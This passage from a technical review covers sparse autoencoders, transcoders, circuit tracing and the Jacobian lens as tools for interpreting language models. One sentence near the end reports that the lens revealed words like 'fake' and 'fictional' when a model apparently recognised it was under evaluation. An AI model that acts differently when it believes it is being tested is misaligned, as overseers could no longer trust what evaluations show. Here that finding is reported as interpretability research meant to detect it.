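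Detecting the phrase "living room" illustrates one reason. The eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved detection in the altered texts, so some of the others had probably captured accidental patterns in the training data.

Sparse coding with a separate search for each input may do better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that, on the small model Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat probing the raw activations. But probing measures how easily information can be read from a dictionary's latents, so even a clear win would not show that the language model uses them.

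### Limited edits to a known circuit

Editing is more informative when researchers already know what a change should do. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used the task from the discussion of feature splitting, in which GPT-2 Small names the person who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible for this, including some that find the repeated name and others that copy the remaining one.

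The researchers edited three properties: the name of the giver, the name of the receiver and the order in which the names first appear. They replaced the original sentence's activation with the activation from a second sentence that differed in one property, and used the model's resulting prediction as the target. They then tried to reproduce that prediction by removing or adding only a few dictionary elements. The number of changes has to be small because, with enough of them, even a random dictionary can replace the whole activation.

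A dictionary built from labels set the standard. It had one element for each value of each property, and swapping one element for another matched the target prediction more than 80% of the time. The SAEs fell short of this, and their success depended on what they had been trained on:

- SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the receiver with two to six edits. They did much worse when their dictionary elements stayed at random starting directions.
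- SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more edits to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes these replaced almost the entire reconstruction. They did no better than the task-trained SAEs with random dictionary elements.

Learned directions therefore have causal value in this test that random directions lack. The test is better evidence than the editing benchmark in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where loosely constrained dictionaries matched trained ones. Shi and colleagues note that both kinds scored near 0.5 at two of that benchmark's three sites, so the comparison was informative only at the third. However, the success on the known circuit doesn't extend to the general-purpose SAEs researchers normally use. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

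### Circuit tracing and error nodes

Circuit tracing is an attempt to describe how latents affect one another as the model produces an answer. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their latents stand in for part of the model's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

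For a given prompt, researchers draw a graph from the input tokens through the active latents to the possible next tokens. Each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to the next. The transcoder never reproduces the MLPs' output exactly, so the graph also includes error nodes that supply the difference. These keep the total correct, but the graph doesn't show what they represent or how the model computed them.

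Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic measured in 2025 how much influence passes through error nodes in an 18-layer language model. As Shi and colleagues report, the figures for two sets of transcoders with 10 million latents each were:

| | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Path influence that avoids every error node | 37% | 61% |
| Completeness of individual connections | 78% | 80% |
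| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Even with the better method, 39% of the weighted influence passed through at least one error node. This differs from the share of activation variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, because a small error can lie on an important path.

The improvement also comes mostly from shorter paths. If each step has a 78% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 3.7 steps avoids them all about 40% of the time. With an 80% chance and 2.3 steps, this rises to about 60%. A cross-layer latent can skip over several layers, so the model itself may take more steps than the graph shows.

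Researchers can test the explained part by intervening on it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph included latents for Texas, and replacing these with latents for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This supports the claim that the model uses these latents, in this case for an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. But the team judged that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Other researchers found that removing the error nodes from an SAE-based circuit severely disrupted its behaviour, so we can't treat the unexplained part as harmless noise.

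### Small components with large effects

SAE training favours the parts of an activation with the most variance, but these may not have the most influence on the output. Suppose an activation (x₁, x₂) affects the output only by adding 10x₁ to it. Reconstruction errors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same squared size, but the first changes the output by 10 and the second doesn't change it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from an Anthropic team, reports a case of this in Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, derives directions from their effect on what the model says instead of from reconstruction. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, the lens gives the direction that, averaged over a thousand texts, most raises the model's tendency to produce it now or later.

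The team asked the model to talk about each concept, then subtracted the average activation for other concepts from the activation for that one to get a concept vector. They approximated each vector with a nonnegative combination of 16 lens directions, which is a sparse code with a fixed dictionary. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance.

They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they exchanged part of the representation of its choice for the corresponding part of another item's. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in:

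- 88% of trials when they exchanged the lens directions themselves
- 59% when they exchanged the small component of the concept vectors
- 5% when they exchanged the remaining 93% or so

Preventing the remainder from affecting the relevant lens directions in later layers reduced its success rate from 5% to zero. The small component therefore accounted for most of the effect on the model's answer.

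The percentages measure each part's influence at equal strength, not its contribution at its normal size, because the researchers gave every change the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so equalizing the lengths strengthened it nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The lens also selects directions for their effect on words, so it should do well on tests that involve naming something. The remainder may matter more for other abilities, since the model could still parse text and write fluently when the team suppressed the lens components.

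*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction selected by this method can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so low variance is not in general a sign of importance.

A method that optimises reconstruction can therefore score well and still miss an important component. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance, for example, could leave out a component that accounts for 7%. It is still unknown whether SAEs omit the lens component. The Anthropic team found that a small fraction of SAE dictionary elements align with it, but, as Shi and colleagues point out, this doesn't measure how well an SAE's full reconstruction preserves it.

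Makelov and colleagues found direct evidence of such omissions in the circuit for names. At one attention head, the giver's and receiver's names affected the model's answer about equally, but the receiver's features were slightly larger. SAEs learned many latents for receivers and very few for givers. When the researchers shrank the receiver's features, the SAEs learned more latents for givers.

Dan Braun and colleagues found in 2024 that the direction with the highest variance at one site had almost no effect on the model after the first token. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Training to preserve outputs can therefore keep a dictionary from devoting many latents to directions that barely affect the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining latents match the model's own features.

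### Dictionaries as tools of discovery

Most of the methods that beat SAEs require the concept to be specified in advance. A probe needs labelled examples, and prompting needs a description. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, an SAE can find concepts that nobody has named, and a supervised method can then test or refine them. A benchmark that begins with a list of concepts doesn't measure the ability to find unnamed ones.

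The circuit for names is a modest example. Researchers had already studied it closely, but the SAE latents suggested several details that earlier work hadn't reported. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite studies in which SAEs helped find unwanted features in a model trained on human preferences and remove bias from a classifier. In their own study, SAEs first seemed valuable for finding accidental correlations and faulty labels, but simpler methods could find them too.

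The Jacobian lens is another rival, because it can also reveal concepts that the researcher didn't specify. In safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. But unlike SAEs, the basic method is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. The case for dictionaries is therefore strongest for features that have no obvious word, provided that researchers test each proposed feature by intervention.

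Laboratories have judged SAEs differently. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research after SAE-based classifiers did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, although the company later released the Gemma Scope 2 collection. Anthropic's researchers still use dictionaries widely. A June 2026 contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and presents a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in another Anthropic note from 2026, describe routinely using dictionary features to read transcripts, build attribution graphs and steer models. They add that these analyses depend on knowing what each feature represents.
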